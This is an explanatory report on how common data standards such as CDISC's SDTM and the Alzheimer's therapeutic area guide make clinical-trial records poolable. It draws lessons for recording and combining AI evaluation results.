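# Common data standards and the pooling of results in clinical trials and AI evaluation

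## What is a data standard, and what does pooling results require?

A data standard is an agreed rule for naming, coding and laying out results, so that people can read data from different sources together. Clinical research has had such standards since around 2000. Regulators in the United States and Japan require them, and researchers have used them to combine trials that rival drug companies ran separately. AI evaluation, which tests what AI models can do and how they behave, has no standard that everyone must follow. Companies, government institutes and academics often ask the same models the same questions but store the results in incompatible formats. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found 31 reporting formats when they gathered public results on more than 22,000 models into one database.

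### Averages and records

A single trial is often too small to settle a question, so researchers combine several. They usually work from published averages. Each trial report gives an estimate of the treatment's effect and a standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is, and the analyst takes a weighted average of the estimates. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* (Doleman and Hardman, 2025) describes the common method, in which a trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise trials count for more. In its example, one blood pressure trial finds a fall of 3.0 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) with a standard error of 1.0, and another finds a fall of 6.1 mmHg with a standard error of 1.4. The weights are about 1 and 0.5, so the combined estimate is about 4 mmHg.

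In a pooled analysis, the analyst obtains the data on every participant in every trial and combines them into one dataset. Statisticians also use "pooling" to mean combining the trials' averages, but here it always means combining participants' records.

An invented example shows what the extra work buys. Two companies each test the same blood pressure drug on 200 people. Trial A reports that the drug lowers pressure by 7 mmHg more than a placebo does, and trial B reports 5. The trials are equally precise, so the combined estimate is 6. Trial A enrolled mostly women and trial B mostly men, which might explain the gap between 7 and 5. So might a difference in dose, or in how the clinics took their readings, and the averages cannot settle it. With the records, the analyst can work out the effect for each sex inside each trial:

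| | Effect in women | Effect in men | Effect in everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 8 mmHg (150 people) | 4 mmHg (50 people) | 7 mmHg |
| Trial B | 8 mmHg (50 people) | 4 mmHg (150 people) | 5 mmHg |
| Both trials | 8 mmHg | 4 mmHg | 6 mmHg |

The drug works twice as well in women as in men, so the combined figure of 6 is wrong for both. If both companies had published separate results for women and men, those averages would have been enough to show this, but a report contains only the breakdowns its authors chose to print. In *Individual participant data*, a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane's reviews of medical evidence, Tierney, Stewart and Clarke (2024) describe record-level data as the most reliable and often the only way to find out whether a treatment's effect varies with the kind of patient.

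However, analysts cannot treat records from different trials as if they came from a single trial. Suppose a drug has no effect. In one trial, 100 patients take the drug and 100 take a placebo, and half of each group recovers. Another trial enrols sicker patients and gives 300 the drug and 100 a placebo, and one in five of each group recovers. If the records are merged, 110 of 400 patients on the drug recover (27.5%) against 70 of 200 on placebo (35%), so the drug looks harmful. Tierney and colleagues warn that treating pooled records as one "mega" trial can bias the comparison in this way. The analysis has to compare patients with others in the same trial, so every record needs a label identifying its trial.

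Pooling individual participants' records often leads to the same conclusion as pooling trial averages. In *Meta-analysis using individual participant data or summary aggregate data*, Tudur Smith, Marcucci and colleagues (2016) examined 190 cases in which researchers had used both methods. The methods agreed on whether the result was statistically significant in 152 cases (80%). In 28 of the other 38, the result was significant only when researchers used individual records. Tudur Smith and colleagues recommend trying the averages first because individual records take more time and money to obtain.

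Pooling published averages instead of individual participants' records tends to miss things beyond the headline result. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis versus aggregate data meta‐analysis* (Van Vogt, Cro and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on trials of moisturisers and other skin care meant to prevent eczema in infants. The risk of eczema with the treatment, relative to the risk without it, was 1.03 from the records and 1.01 from the averages, so neither method found an effect. Only two trials had published usable figures on the time until eczema appeared, and these suggested a real delay (a hazard ratio of 0.59, where 1 means no effect). The records allowed the same calculation for nine trials, which gave a hazard ratio of 0.86, with a margin of error that included no effect. Only the records allowed a pooled analysis by the infant's age, by inherited risk, or by how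 faithfully families had followed the treatment.

### The coding problem

To analyse the blood pressure trials by sex, researchers first have to identify which participants are women. Rebecca Kush, then president of the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC), used this example at a workshop on data sharing, which the Institute of Medicine's *Standardization to Enhance Data Sharing* (2013) summarises. She explained that some trials record male as 1 and female as 0, while others use 1 and 2, M and F, or a code of their own. People often had to go through the data by hand just to count the men and women in a study.

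Anyone who knows what the codes mean can fix this quickly, but guessing is risky. Suppose trial A codes men as 1 and women as 0, trial B does the opposite, and the analyst merges the two columns as they stand. The software gives no error message, but the group labelled women now combines trial A's 150 women, who had an effect of 8 mmHg, with trial B's 150 men, who had an effect of 4, for an average of 6. The group labelled men combines 50 men with an effect of 4 and 50 women with an effect of 8, so its average is also 6. The merged data therefore show no difference between the sexes.

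A data standard prevents this by fixing the code in advance. Without one, the analyst has to convert data already recorded into a common form, which data managers call mapping, and needs documentation of what each trial's codes meant.

CDISC is the nonprofit that writes the main data standards for clinical trials, including the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), a standard layout for the data a trial collects. CDISC grew out of informal meetings of data scientists, statisticians and researchers who wanted to make research on new medicines easier to submit and review, according to *Clinical data standards and the new world of research science* (Bobbitt, LeRoy and colleagues, 2019). *A CDISC Implementation Maturity Model* (Kamble, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Japanese counterpart now require standardised study data in drug applications.

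The Critical Path Institute (C-Path) is a nonprofit, founded in 2005, that runs consortia of drug companies, regulators, researchers and patient groups. C-Path's *Critical Path Institute Celebrates 20 Years of Advancing Drug Development* (2025) describes its approach as neutral and "precompetitive", meaning that rivals cooperate on shared tools before they compete over products. C-Path and CDISC have written therapeutic area user guides, each of which shows how to record the data particular to one disease.

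### An AI test from prompt to score

AI evaluation also involves records and averages. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A made-up example has 500 multiple-choice science questions. Question 17 is "Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?", with four possible answers: (A) Mars, (B) Mercury, (C) Venus and (D) Earth.

A program called a harness runs the test. It reads question 17, adds an instruction such as "Answer with one letter", and sends this prompt to the model along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The model replies that Mercury is closest to the Sun, so the answer is B. The harness picks out the letter, compares it with the answer key and gives the answer a score of 1. It repeats this for the other 499 questions and divides the total score by 500. If the model gets 360 right, its published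 score is 72%.

That 72% comes from the evaluation log, which records what the model was given, what it did and how the harness scored it. A full log also includes the model version and settings. The results for single questions, such as the 1 for question 17, are instance-level data and correspond to participant records in a clinical trial. If two models both score 72% but one fails mainly in chemistry and the other mainly in physics, evaluators can see the difference only in the instance-level data. AI evaluators have one advantage over doctors in that two laboratories can put the same question to the same model and compare the results line by line, whereas two trials almost never treat the same patient.

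Many current tests require a model to do more than give an answer. To repair a faulty program, for example, a model has to open files, change them and run checks. It can do this only inside a scaffold, which consists of the tools, prompts and control loop that let a model act as an agent. A score on such a test therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, explicitly states.

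Even the vocabulary of AI evaluation is unsettled. Anthropic calls a scaffold an "agent harness". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from a ten-member group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for what others call a benchmark. Both use "trial" for one attempt at one question, which is unrelated to a clinical trial.

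### Four things called standards

The word "standard" is used even more loosely. Bobbitt and colleagues, who write on behalf of CDISC, concede that "there is no standard way to describe a standard". Carolyn Compton, then head of C-Path, told the workshop at which Kush spoke that her institute developed "consensus measurement, method, and data standards", which are three different things. Rules about what to publish are a fourth kind of standard, and the rest of this report depends on distinguishing the four.

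| What the standard settles | Medical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether a child develops eczema by the age of one to three | Ability to answer graduate-level science questions |
| How it is measured (the measurement protocol) | Examination against set criteria, a doctor's diagnosis or a parent's report | Wording of the prompt, settings of the model, method of scoring |
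| How it is recorded (the data standard) | One code for sex in every trial | One set of fields for every result, including whether a high score is good or bad |
| What is reported to readers | PRISMA, a list of what a review of trials must disclose | A rule that evaluators publish the settings and the margin of error with each score |

Two trials can follow the same data standard and still mean different things by the same entry. Two eczema trials, for example, can both enter "yes" in a column of the same name, one because a doctor examined the child against written criteria and the other because a parent said the child had eczema. Reviewers can sometimes fix this from a trial's records. In one of the trials that Van Vogt and colleagues studied, the published figure mixed doctors' diagnoses with parents' reports. The reviewers were able to exclude the parents' reports only because the trial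 had recorded who made each diagnosis.

Bobbitt and colleagues write that CDISC's standards specify how to collect data, but not which data to collect or which questions to ask. A shared format also does not correct a poor question. Vicki Seyfert-Margolis of the FDA gave the workshop the example of race, for which a standard code still produces inaccurate information if the questionnaire's categories do not fit the people answering it.

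Alzheimer's researchers standardised their measurements first and their data later. A consortium known as CERAD developed the first standard set of clinical, psychological and pathological assessments for the disease, according to *Perspectives from Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers site directors on the early steps* (2026). The network of US research centres that used this measurement protocol still chose to set up a minimum database in 1997, with a common set of items, so that the centres' data would be comparable.

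In AI evaluation, the protocol is harder to standardize because evaluators do not always want it to be the same for every model. Under the International Network's guidance, scoring should always be the same, but prompts and settings may need to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance, an adjustment evaluators call elicitation. The protocol also greatly affects the result. Batzner and colleagues cite one model, LLaMA 65B, whose reported scores on the same benchmark were 63.7 and 48.8 because the testers had used different harnesses.

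### What "precondition" can mean

People who say AI evaluators need a common data standard before they can pool their results may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

Results can be pooled without a common data standard. The records must be in a single layout at the moment of analysis, but the analyst can create that layout after the data have been collected. Tierney and colleagues consider it inevitable that trials will define and collect data differently, and describe re-coding the data into a common format as relatively straightforward. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group has been assembling the records of breast cancer trials since 1985, years before CDISC existed. When pooling is impossible, it is usually because nobody recorded or kept essential information. Conversion cannot recover patients' sex if the trial didn't collect it,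 or a prompt that an AI laboratory has deleted.

Advocates of the standards tend to make a more modest claim, that pooling without a standard is possible but takes more work. Compton told the workshop that without standards pooling is "difficult". Kit Howard, speaking for CDISC in *Navigating data standards in public health* (2024), said that adopting them makes it easier to merge data from several studies. It is less clear how much of the work a standard would save. Tierney and colleagues say that a record-level review of treatments typically takes two years or more, but part of that time is spent tracing the original investigators and persuading them to share their data, which a standard file format would not speed up.

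The remaining claim is that pooling without a standard is possible but unreliable, because the analyst gets a wrong answer. The reversed sex codes produced a wrong answer in the blood pressure trials, and a data standard would have prevented that. A data standard would not have helped if the two companies had measured blood pressure in incompatible ways. For AI, we therefore need to establish which of the three claims holds, and whether evaluators lack a common way of recording results or a common way of producing them.

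## How do the CDISC standards make trial data comparable?

CDISC's standards cover a measurement from when clinic staff write it down to when a statistician uses it. Clinical Data Acquisition Standards Harmonization (CDASH) covers the forms staff fill in. SDTM covers the tables in which a company stores and submits its data, and the Analysis Data Model (ADaM) covers the datasets from which it calculates its results. An invented reading from trial A, one of the two blood pressure trials in the previous section, shows how the three standards are used together. On 16 March 2026, two weeks after a participant's first dose, a nurse measures her systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) at 148 mmHg.

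### From the clinic to a stored record

The nurse enters the reading on a case report form, which has the same questions for every participant. CDASH recommends fields for the form and names for them. HL7's *CDISC Mapping FHIR IG*, a guide to converting hospital records into CDISC's formats, lists fields for the date, time, result, unit, participant's position and part of the body. The result field is "highly recommended", and the field for the part of the body is optional. FDA does not require CDASH, but FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) for drug companies notes that a standard form makes it easier to trace results back to their source.

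The hospital's electronic records often already contain much of what the form asks for, but in a format that the trial's database cannot use. Staff then type it in again, which slows them down and increases the risk of mistakes, according to FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). FDA and the University of California, San Francisco are working on using hospital records directly in a breast cancer trial.

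Trial A's database might hold the reading in a column called SYS_BP, while trial B's company might have chosen another name. Each company converts its data to SDTM before sending them to FDA. pharmaverse's *VS*, a tutorial on open-source software for drug trials, goes through the conversion for vital signs. The program takes the number from SYS_BP, attaches the standard code SYSBP and the unit mmHg, and fills in the date, visit and position from other columns. The nurse's reading becomes one row of a table, shown here with its columns listed downwards:

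| Variable | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| STUDYID | TRIAL-A | The trial |
| DOMAIN | VS | The table, in this case vital signs |
| USUBJID | A-01-1015 | The participant |
| VSSEQ | 7 | A number that separates this row from her other vital signs |
| VSTESTCD | SYSBP | Short code for the measurement |
| VSTEST | Systolic Blood Pressure | Full name of the measurement |
| VSPOS | SITTING | Her position during the reading |
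| VSORRES | 148 | The result as the clinic recorded it |
| VSORRESU | mmHg | The clinic's unit |
| VSSTRESC | 148 | The result in the standard unit, as text |
| VSSTRESN | 148 | The result in the standard unit, as a number |
| VSSTRESU | mmHg | The standard unit |
| VISIT | WEEK 2 | The planned visit |
| VSDTC | 2026-03-16T10:20 | Date and time, which the form collects separately |
| VSDY | 15 | Day of the trial, counting the first dose as day 1 |

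The names are cryptic partly because the file format that FDA requires allows only eight characters for each.

The result appears in both original and standard units because clinics do not all use the same units. If a clinic records a temperature of 98.6 °F, the tutorial's program keeps that figure and adds 37.00 °C, so an analyst can compare clinics and still check the conversion. SDTM also stores the standard result as text because some results, such as "negative", are not numbers.

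SDTM classifies variables as required, expected or permissible. A required variable must have a value in every row. An expected variable must have a column, even if some rows are blank, and a company can leave out a permissible variable if the trial did not collect it. HL7 lists the test code as required and the result as expected, but the participant's position only as permissible. A trial can therefore conform fully without recording whether participants were sitting or lying down.

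If trial B's company has converted its data in the same way, an analyst can put one table under the other and select every row with the code SYSBP. Participants' sex is coded M or F in a separate demographics table, so the analyst no longer has to find out what 1 and 0 meant in each trial. The participant identifier links the two tables, and the trial identifier keeps each comparison within a single trial. FDA defines the participant identifier as unique across all studies of one product, but two companies could give different people the same identifier, so the analyst should match rows on the trial identifier as well.

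### Tables and vocabularies

SDTM sorts observations into classes. *Accelerating drug development for Alzheimer's disease through the use of data standards*, by Neville, Kopko and colleagues, lists these as events, interventions and findings. Each class contains several tables, called domains.

| Class | What it covers | Examples of domains |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Things that happen to a participant | Adverse events (AE), completing or leaving the trial (DS) |
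| Interventions | Treatments a participant receives | Doses of the trial drug (EC), other medicines (CM) |
| Findings | Results of planned tests and questions | Vital signs (VS), laboratory tests (LB), questionnaires (QS) |

Domains in the same class share a design. Laboratory results are in the column LBORRES and blood pressures are in VSORRES, so a program written for one needs little change to read the other. A few domains fall outside the classes, including demographics (DM), which has one row per participant, and the trial summary (TS). The therapeutic area user guides explain how to apply the domains to specific diseases, and companies can create a custom domain for data that fit nowhere else.

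Companies also need to use the same terms within the fixed columns. FDA gives the example of hematocrit, the share of blood that consists of red cells. A person can recognize "Hematocrit = 44", "Hct = 44" and "Hct Lab Test = 44" as the same result, but a program cannot. CDISC therefore publishes lists of permitted terms, called controlled terminology, for tests, units, body positions and much else. SYSBP, mmHg and SITTING come from these lists. For adverse events, companies use a medical dictionary called MedDRA, which groups "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction".

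Some information doesn't fit any of the standard columns. Suppose a doctor ticked a box on the form to say that the reading of 148 was clinically significant. The vital signs domain has no variable for this, so the answer goes into a supplemental table called SUPPVS. Each row contains one extra value, its name and a pointer to the record it belongs to. Supplemental tables keep information that a rigid layout would lose, but companies often choose the names of the extra fields themselves, which makes the values harder to pool. FDA tells companies to use these tables only for key data that do not fit elsewhere, and generally not to use them for variables that support the main analyses.

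Companies also describe the tables in a file called define.xml, which lists the variables in each dataset, the codes they can contain and the source of each value. Both people and programs can read this file. According to SAS, the software company whose file format FDA uses, FDA began recommending such files in 2005. Before that, companies described their data in PDF documents. They still write a reviewer's guide in prose for anything that needs explaining.

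### From the stored record to a published result

SDTM tables are awkward to analyse. The adverse events domain, for example, has no column for treatment, sex or age. ADaM datasets put such variables next to the results, so a statistician can compare groups with little further programming. In the ADaM dataset for vital signs, the nurse's reading becomes a row with the value for analysis (148), the participant's pressure before treatment (say 162), the change (−14), and her treatment, sex and age. ADaM datasets can also include rows for values that a program calculates. The vital signs dataset in *MDR Concepts Home*, a demonstration by the software vendor Sycamore Informatics, takes its test codes from SDTM and adds rows for body mass index.

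The ADaM row can also keep the number 7 from the SDTM record. A reviewer who doubts trial A's figure of 8 mmHg for women can find the rows it was calculated from and use the 7 to trace one of them back to the nurse's reading. An annotated copy of the case report form shows which question the nurse was answering. To make this tracing possible, FDA expects companies to build their ADaM datasets from the SDTM ones and, where practical, to include every SDTM variable they used in a calculation.

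ADaM leaves many statistical choices to the company. If a participant misses the last visit, one company might fill the gap with her previous reading, while another might estimate a value from similar participants, and both datasets could conform to ADaM. Researchers who pool trials therefore have a reason to start from the SDTM records and recalculate every result by a single method.

### What automated checks can catch

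Because SDTM fixes the columns and codes, a program can check a dataset against a list of rules. For the nurse's reading, it can confirm that SYSBP is a permitted code, that the date has the right format, that the result has a unit, and that the participant also appears in the demographics table.

FDA runs automated checks as soon as a submission arrives. The first uses the start date in the trial summary to determine whether the standards apply, which they generally do for trials that began after 17 December 2016. FDA's system then checks that the required datasets are present under the correct labels, and a serious error stops the submission from going further. CDISC publishes more detailed rules for testing whether data follow its standards, and FDA has its own rules for testing whether reviewers can use the data. FDA advises companies to check their data before submitting them, and to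 correct each discrepancy or explain it in the reviewer's guide.

Some discrepancies are deliberate because FDA asks for them. When a person enrols in the same trial more than once, FDA wants an additional identifier in several domains, even though this can trigger errors. It also wants companies to leave the treatment field blank for people who failed screening, which is inconsistent with CDISC's implementation guide.

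The more serious limitation is that a correctly formatted value can be false. If the nurse had typed 184 instead of 148, the record would still pass the checks because it would have a permitted code, a valid date and a unit. The checks would also miss a participant who was recorded as sitting when she was lying down, or a clinic that recorded the average of three readings when the others recorded the first.

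FDA's guide contains an error of this sort. To show why position matters, it gives a systolic pressure of 90 mmHg lying down and 110 mmHg after three minutes standing. It then calls this a drop of 20 mmHg on standing, a sign of a disorder called orthostatic hypotension, although the figures show a rise. Every value is in the right format, and only someone who understands the readings would notice the problem. The guide also warns companies not to treat CDISC's conformance criteria as the only test of whether their data are adequate.

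### How companies' data still differ

There is little systematic evidence on how differently companies apply the same standard. Most of it comes from FDA's guide, which describes problems without giving their frequency.

One common error is adding zeros to the participant identifier in some datasets but not others, so that a program cannot match records belonging to the same person. In trial A, this could prevent the program from linking a woman's blood pressure to her sex. FDA often has to ask companies to submit the data again. Companies also frequently mark an adverse event as serious but leave out the reason, such as a stay in hospital, even when the clinic recorded it.

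Other differences come from the trials' protocols rather than from errors. Trials usually count adverse events that begin after treatment starts, but each protocol specifies when to stop counting. One company might count everything after the first dose, and another might stop 30 days after the last dose. A stroke two months after the end of treatment would then count only in the first trial, even though both companies recorded it identically. An analyst with the records can fix this by applying one definition to both trials, if both collected adverse events for long enough.

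Some trial data has no standard to follow. In many trials, a committee of doctors decides whether, for example, a reported heart attack really was one. According to FDA's guide, no standard exists for recording these decisions, so each company has to propose its own approach. Companies may also use different versions of SDTM, and a single trial can contain more than one. FDA asks companies to list the versions in the trial summary.

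SDTM removes much of the work of decoding and rearranging data, but because of these differences, analysts still have to read each trial's protocol and documentation before combining its data with another trial's.

### What uniform data let FDA reviewers do

FDA's experience is the best-known evidence that the standards are useful. At the 2012 workshop that the Institute of Medicine summarised, FDA adviser Ron Fitzmartin said that new drug applications still arrived in extremely variable formats, which made it hard for reviewers to investigate safety questions in time. A program written for one company's data would not necessarily run on another's.

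Uniform data changed this, because FDA could write a program once and use it on any application in SDTM format. Fitzmartin described a tool, developed by FDA reviewers, that ran more than 200 automated assessments for signs that a drug was causing harm. Within a month of getting it, medical officers found multiple previously undetected adverse events, including anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and pancreatitis. The agency could also automate more than 50 routine analyses, such as those of who took part, how much of the drug they received and why some left the trial. Another tool converted SDTM data for a program that displays signs of liver damage, so reviewers could go straight from an unusual result to the patient's records.

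The discovery of missed cases comes from an official's brief account. The workshop summary does not give the number of cases, the number of false alarms or whether any finding changed a decision about a drug. The effect of the standard also cannot be separated from that of the software, since a good tool might have found the same cases in data converted by hand. The section of FDA's latest assessment on the impact of requiring standards contains no figures on the speed or quality of reviews.

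Fitzmartin was also describing tools for reviewing applications. Pooling the trials of rival companies is a different task, although reusing software makes both easier.

### New versions and an old file format

The standards keep changing. FDA's guide of December 2025 mentions SDTM 2.0 and version 3.4 of the SDTM implementation guide. A newer edition, FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026), came out in June 2026. During 2025, FDA assessed SDTM 3.0, version 4.0 of the SDTM implementation guide and ADaM 3.0, all of which CDISC was still developing.

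The file format has changed much less. SDTM determines how a company arranges its tables, but the company also has to save them in a file that FDA's computers can open. That file is a SAS transport file, or XPT, a format that dates from the 1980s and that FDA adopted in 1999. *Breaking Free from the XPT*, by Straub, Parmar and Masel, lists its restrictions. Besides the limit on names, a text value can have no more than 200 characters, and the format cannot directly store letters outside the basic English set. It also pads short values with blanks, which can waste up to 70% of the space.

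FDA has been looking to replace XPT for over a decade. Gaffney (2013) reported in *FDA Looks to Evaluate Probable Replacement for Current Drug, Biologic Data Submission* that the agency was about to test a new format, but XPT remained in use. In 2022 the agency concluded that JSON, a text format that websites widely use to exchange data, would be the best successor. CDISC has developed a version for trial data called Dataset-JSON. Each file gives the name, label and type of each column, followed by the rows.

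A pilot that ended in April 2024 found that Dataset-JSON could work. A year later, FDA asked the industry in *Electronic Study Data Submission; Data Standards* (2025) whether it should accept the new format. Most industry comments were positive, according to Atorus Research, which develops software for Dataset-JSON.

FDA then ran another test, with data from five clinical and three nonclinical studies. Companies sent the original XPT files, the same data converted to JSON, and the JSON files converted back to XPT. In its June 2026 assessment, FDA concluded that Dataset-JSON was no better than its existing processes and that adopting it too early could make reviewers less productive. The agency plans to take part in more tests but has set no dates, so XPT remains the required format.

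Even a format change that keeps the same variables and codes requires new software throughout the industry. Straub and colleagues, who work for three large drug companies, ran into this problem in autumn 2025, when their working group sent FDA a trial submission in Dataset-JSON. The checking software they used did not yet support the current version of the format, so they had to document the gap in their submission.

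A new file format would also do little for data that do not suit SDTM. Drug companies increasingly want to use real-world data, which come from ordinary medical care and insurance claims, where patients do not follow a trial's schedule of visits and tests. Duke-Margolis (2025), a health policy institute at Duke University, told FDA that SDTM and ADaM are poorly suited to such complex data, that converting the data can lose information, and that moving to Dataset-JSON would not entirely solve this. In April 2025 FDA asked for comments on accepting real-world data in FHIR, a format that hospitals already use to exchange patients' records.

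## How was the Alzheimer's standard written, and what did it reveal?

CDISC designed SDTM for trials of any disease, so the standard worked best for data that every trial collects. A company records side effects and the other medicines patients take in much the same way whether its drug treats asthma or Alzheimer's disease. Efficacy data, which show whether the drug works, vary far more from disease to disease. A trial of a blood pressure drug can rely on one number from a cuff, whereas an Alzheimer's trial may need memory tests, brain scans and measurements of proteins in spinal fluid.

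According to the National Cancer Institute's training webinar *Therapeutic Area User Guides* (2019), CDISC's general standards mainly gave examples of safety data, and users poorly understood how to apply them to efficacy data. Alzforum's news report on the first Alzheimer's guide, *New AD Data Standard*, describes SDTM as a vocabulary for side effects, doses and vital signs that left out measurements unique to each disease. Two companies could both conform to SDTM and still use different codes for the same memory test.

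C-Path's Alzheimer's consortium, the Coalition Against Major Diseases, began pooling the records of placebo patients from its member companies' past trials before the Alzheimer's standard existed. Bron Kisler of CDISC told Alzforum that the coalition had asked for a common standard to which it could map these records.

### From lists of tests to a published guide

C-Path and CDISC released version 1.0 in October 2011. Applied Clinical Trials' *Critical Path Institute and CDISC Announce Release of Data Standard for Alzheimer's* (2011) gives its aim as helping companies and other researchers collect data that they could reliably pool and compare. The guide dealt with patients who had mild to moderate Alzheimer's, the group that most drug trials had studied. It covered three kinds of data:

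- the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale–Cognitive subscale (ADAS-Cog), a set of short tests of memory, language and other abilities
- a person's variants of the APOE gene, which affect the risk of the disease
- the levels of two proteins, amyloid beta and tau, in spinal fluid.

Even this short list required several new SDTM domains, as Neville and colleagues report, and an agreed set of terms for the gene variants.

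By then, researchers were starting trials in people at earlier stages of the disease, including those with mild cognitive impairment, whose memory is worse than normal but who do not have dementia. Version 2.0 therefore focused on biomarkers, which are physical signs of a disease, such as a protein level or the volume of part of the brain. Neville and colleagues date this version to 2013, and CDISC's *CFAST Develops Processes to Accelerate Understanding of Alzheimer's disease and Asthma* (2014) announced it the following January. Version 2.0 added ten scales of thinking and daily functioning, details of how staff handle spinal fluid, and three types of brain scan.

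Neville and colleagues describe how the team wrote version 2.0. The coalition's scientists first listed the kinds of data that matter in studies of Alzheimer's and mild cognitive impairment. They compared the list with the data dictionaries of the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large study of brain scans and other biomarkers that began in 2004. A data dictionary lists and defines a study's variables. The team combined the two sources and removed duplicates, anything CDISC's standards already covered, and anything irrelevant or out of scope. That left 49 tables of data elements, which the team sorted into brain imaging, spinal fluid and clinical assessments.

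Doctors then had to explain to data experts how a clinic produces a result, and learn from them how SDTM stores it. The National Cancer Institute gives an example from prostate cancer, in which a doctor explains that patients usually report certain symptoms and then have an examination. The data expert asks which tests the clinic uses, how staff perform them and what kind of results they give.

The two sides recorded their answers in concept maps, diagrams that show the steps leading to a result and the details that can alter it. The map for spinal fluid shows the steps from drawing a sample from the patient's back to measuring it in the laboratory, with labels for the SDTM domain that holds each piece of information. The doctors could check whether the map described their work accurately, and the data experts could turn it into rows and columns.

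The draft went to a small group of reviewers, then to a CDISC council responsible for the quality of all the guides, and then to the public. The council considered the public's comments before approving the final text. The whole process took more than 12 months.

Both versions covered only how to store data in SDTM, not how to design the clinics' forms (CDASH) or the datasets for analysis (ADaM). Copyright caused another gap, because CDISC gives its standards away but other organisations own some of the tests doctors use. The team had already written specifications for one scale, the Clinical Dementia Rating, but in 2017 it was still negotiating with the scale's owner over how to publish them.

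ADNI had supplied much of the raw material for the standard but, according to Alzforum, had no plans to adopt it when version 1.0 came out. The academic network that ran ADNI had no plans to adopt it either, because its trials were not meant for drug applications. Virginia Buckles, who worked on a long-running study of families with inherited Alzheimer's, was also cautious, because changing tests and data collection partway through might leave her group unable to use its earliest measurements.

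### One test, seven forms

The trials in the coalition's database had one outcome measure in common, ADAS-Cog. Because so many trials used it, people had assumed it was already standardised. Neville and colleagues compared the case report forms of seven trials, each from a different sponsor (the organisation responsible for a trial). The forms had 11, 12 or 13 items, in varying orders, and 11 of the items appeared on all seven forms.

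| | Items on the form | Item 4 | Items beyond the common 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 13 | Delayed recall | Delayed recall, number cancellation |
| Study 2 | 13 | Commands | Delayed recall, concentration |
| Study 3 | 12 | Constructional praxis | Concentration |
| Study 4 | 13 | Delayed recall | Delayed recall, concentration |
| Study 5 | 13 | Delayed recall | Delayed recall, concentration |
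| Study 6 | 12 | Constructional praxis | Concentration |
| Study 7 | 11 | Constructional praxis | None |

In delayed recall, patients try to remember words from a list they learned earlier in the session. In the commands item, they follow instructions such as "make a fist", and in constructional praxis, they copy shapes.

The number of items on a form is not enough to identify the version. Studies 1 and 2 both used 13 items, but study 1 had a number cancellation task where study 2 had an item on concentration. Only studies 3 and 6 had the same items in the same order. Item names also varied. Study 4's form lists "difficulty with spontaneous speech" where the others have "word finding difficulty", which is probably the same item.

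Suppose an analyst merges the first three studies by item number. For simplicity, assume that each study has one patient, that all three patients have the same abilities, and that the score counts errors. Each patient forgets 6 words after a delay, gets 1 command wrong and copies 2 shapes incorrectly.

| | Patient in study 1 | Patient in study 2 | Patient in study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Merged by number:** item 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
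| **Merged by content:** delayed recall | 6 (was item 4) | 6 (was item 3) | Not on the form |
| **Merged by content:** commands | 1 (was item 2) | 1 (was item 4) | 1 (was item 3) |
| **Merged by content:** constructional praxis | 2 (was item 3) | 2 (was item 5) | 2 (was item 4) |

In the first row, three identical patients appear to differ greatly, and their average score of 3 does not measure anything. As with the reversed codes for sex in the blood pressure trials, the software would give no warning, because 6, 1 and 2 are all plausible scores.

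Comparing patients only with others in the same trial would not solve this. Each trial's comparison of drug and placebo would be sound, but the pooled effect on "item 4" would mix effects on memory, following instructions and copying shapes, so a drug that helped only memory would look weaker than it was.

Using total scores would not solve the problem either. On these three tasks, the patient in study 1 makes 9 errors in total and the patient in study 3 makes 3, only because study 3's form has no delayed recall. Anyone averaging the totals from published reports would run into the same problem, and could not detect it from a report that called the test only "ADAS-Cog".

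The lower three rows of the table show the records after mapping to the Alzheimer's standard. The standard codes each item by its content, regardless of its position on the original form, so the 11 common items match across all the trials. An analyst can then add up those 11 to get a total that covers the same abilities in every trial. Neville and colleagues also kept a record of how each trial had originally presented the items.

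The original order of the tasks could matter because study 2's form puts one other task between learning the words and recalling them, while study 1's form puts two. If clinics gave the tasks in that order, patients in study 2 may have had a shorter wait and an easier test. However, not all of the sponsors' contacts could confirm that clinics followed the order on the form. The test's instructions recommend giving word recognition last, but none of the seven forms lists it last. Either the clinics departed from the instructions or the forms do not show the order they used, and relabelling the data cannot determine which.

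Mapping also could not supply items that a trial had left out. Only four of the seven forms include delayed recall, so an analyst studying it would have to leave out the other three trials. The word lists also differed between trials, and some may have been harder to remember.

Neville and colleagues credit the standard with revealing these differences. Any team that had compared the forms item by item would have found them even without CDISC, but the standard made that comparison necessary, because nobody can assign a common code to an item without first working out what the item is.

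### The limits of recording: spinal fluid

ADAS-Cog scores differed partly because the forms labelled and ordered the items differently, which mapping can correct. Spinal fluid measurements can differ even when two laboratories label them identically. Researchers value these measurements because levels of amyloid beta and tau can help identify people likely to develop dementia. But the measured levels also depend on where in the spine the doctor inserts the needle, what kind of tube holds the sample and which technique the laboratory uses. Neville and colleagues found that published papers and trial protocols often left out such details. They cite an estimate that events before analysis account for more than 70% of the variation in similar blood measurements.

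Version 2.0 therefore includes places to record the conditions under which staff took and stored each sample:

- the location of the puncture, the time of day and the thickness of the needle
- the material of the storage tube
- the number of times the sample was frozen and thawed.

For brain scans, the equivalent details include the scanner, the software and, for some types of scan, whether the patient had been fasting.

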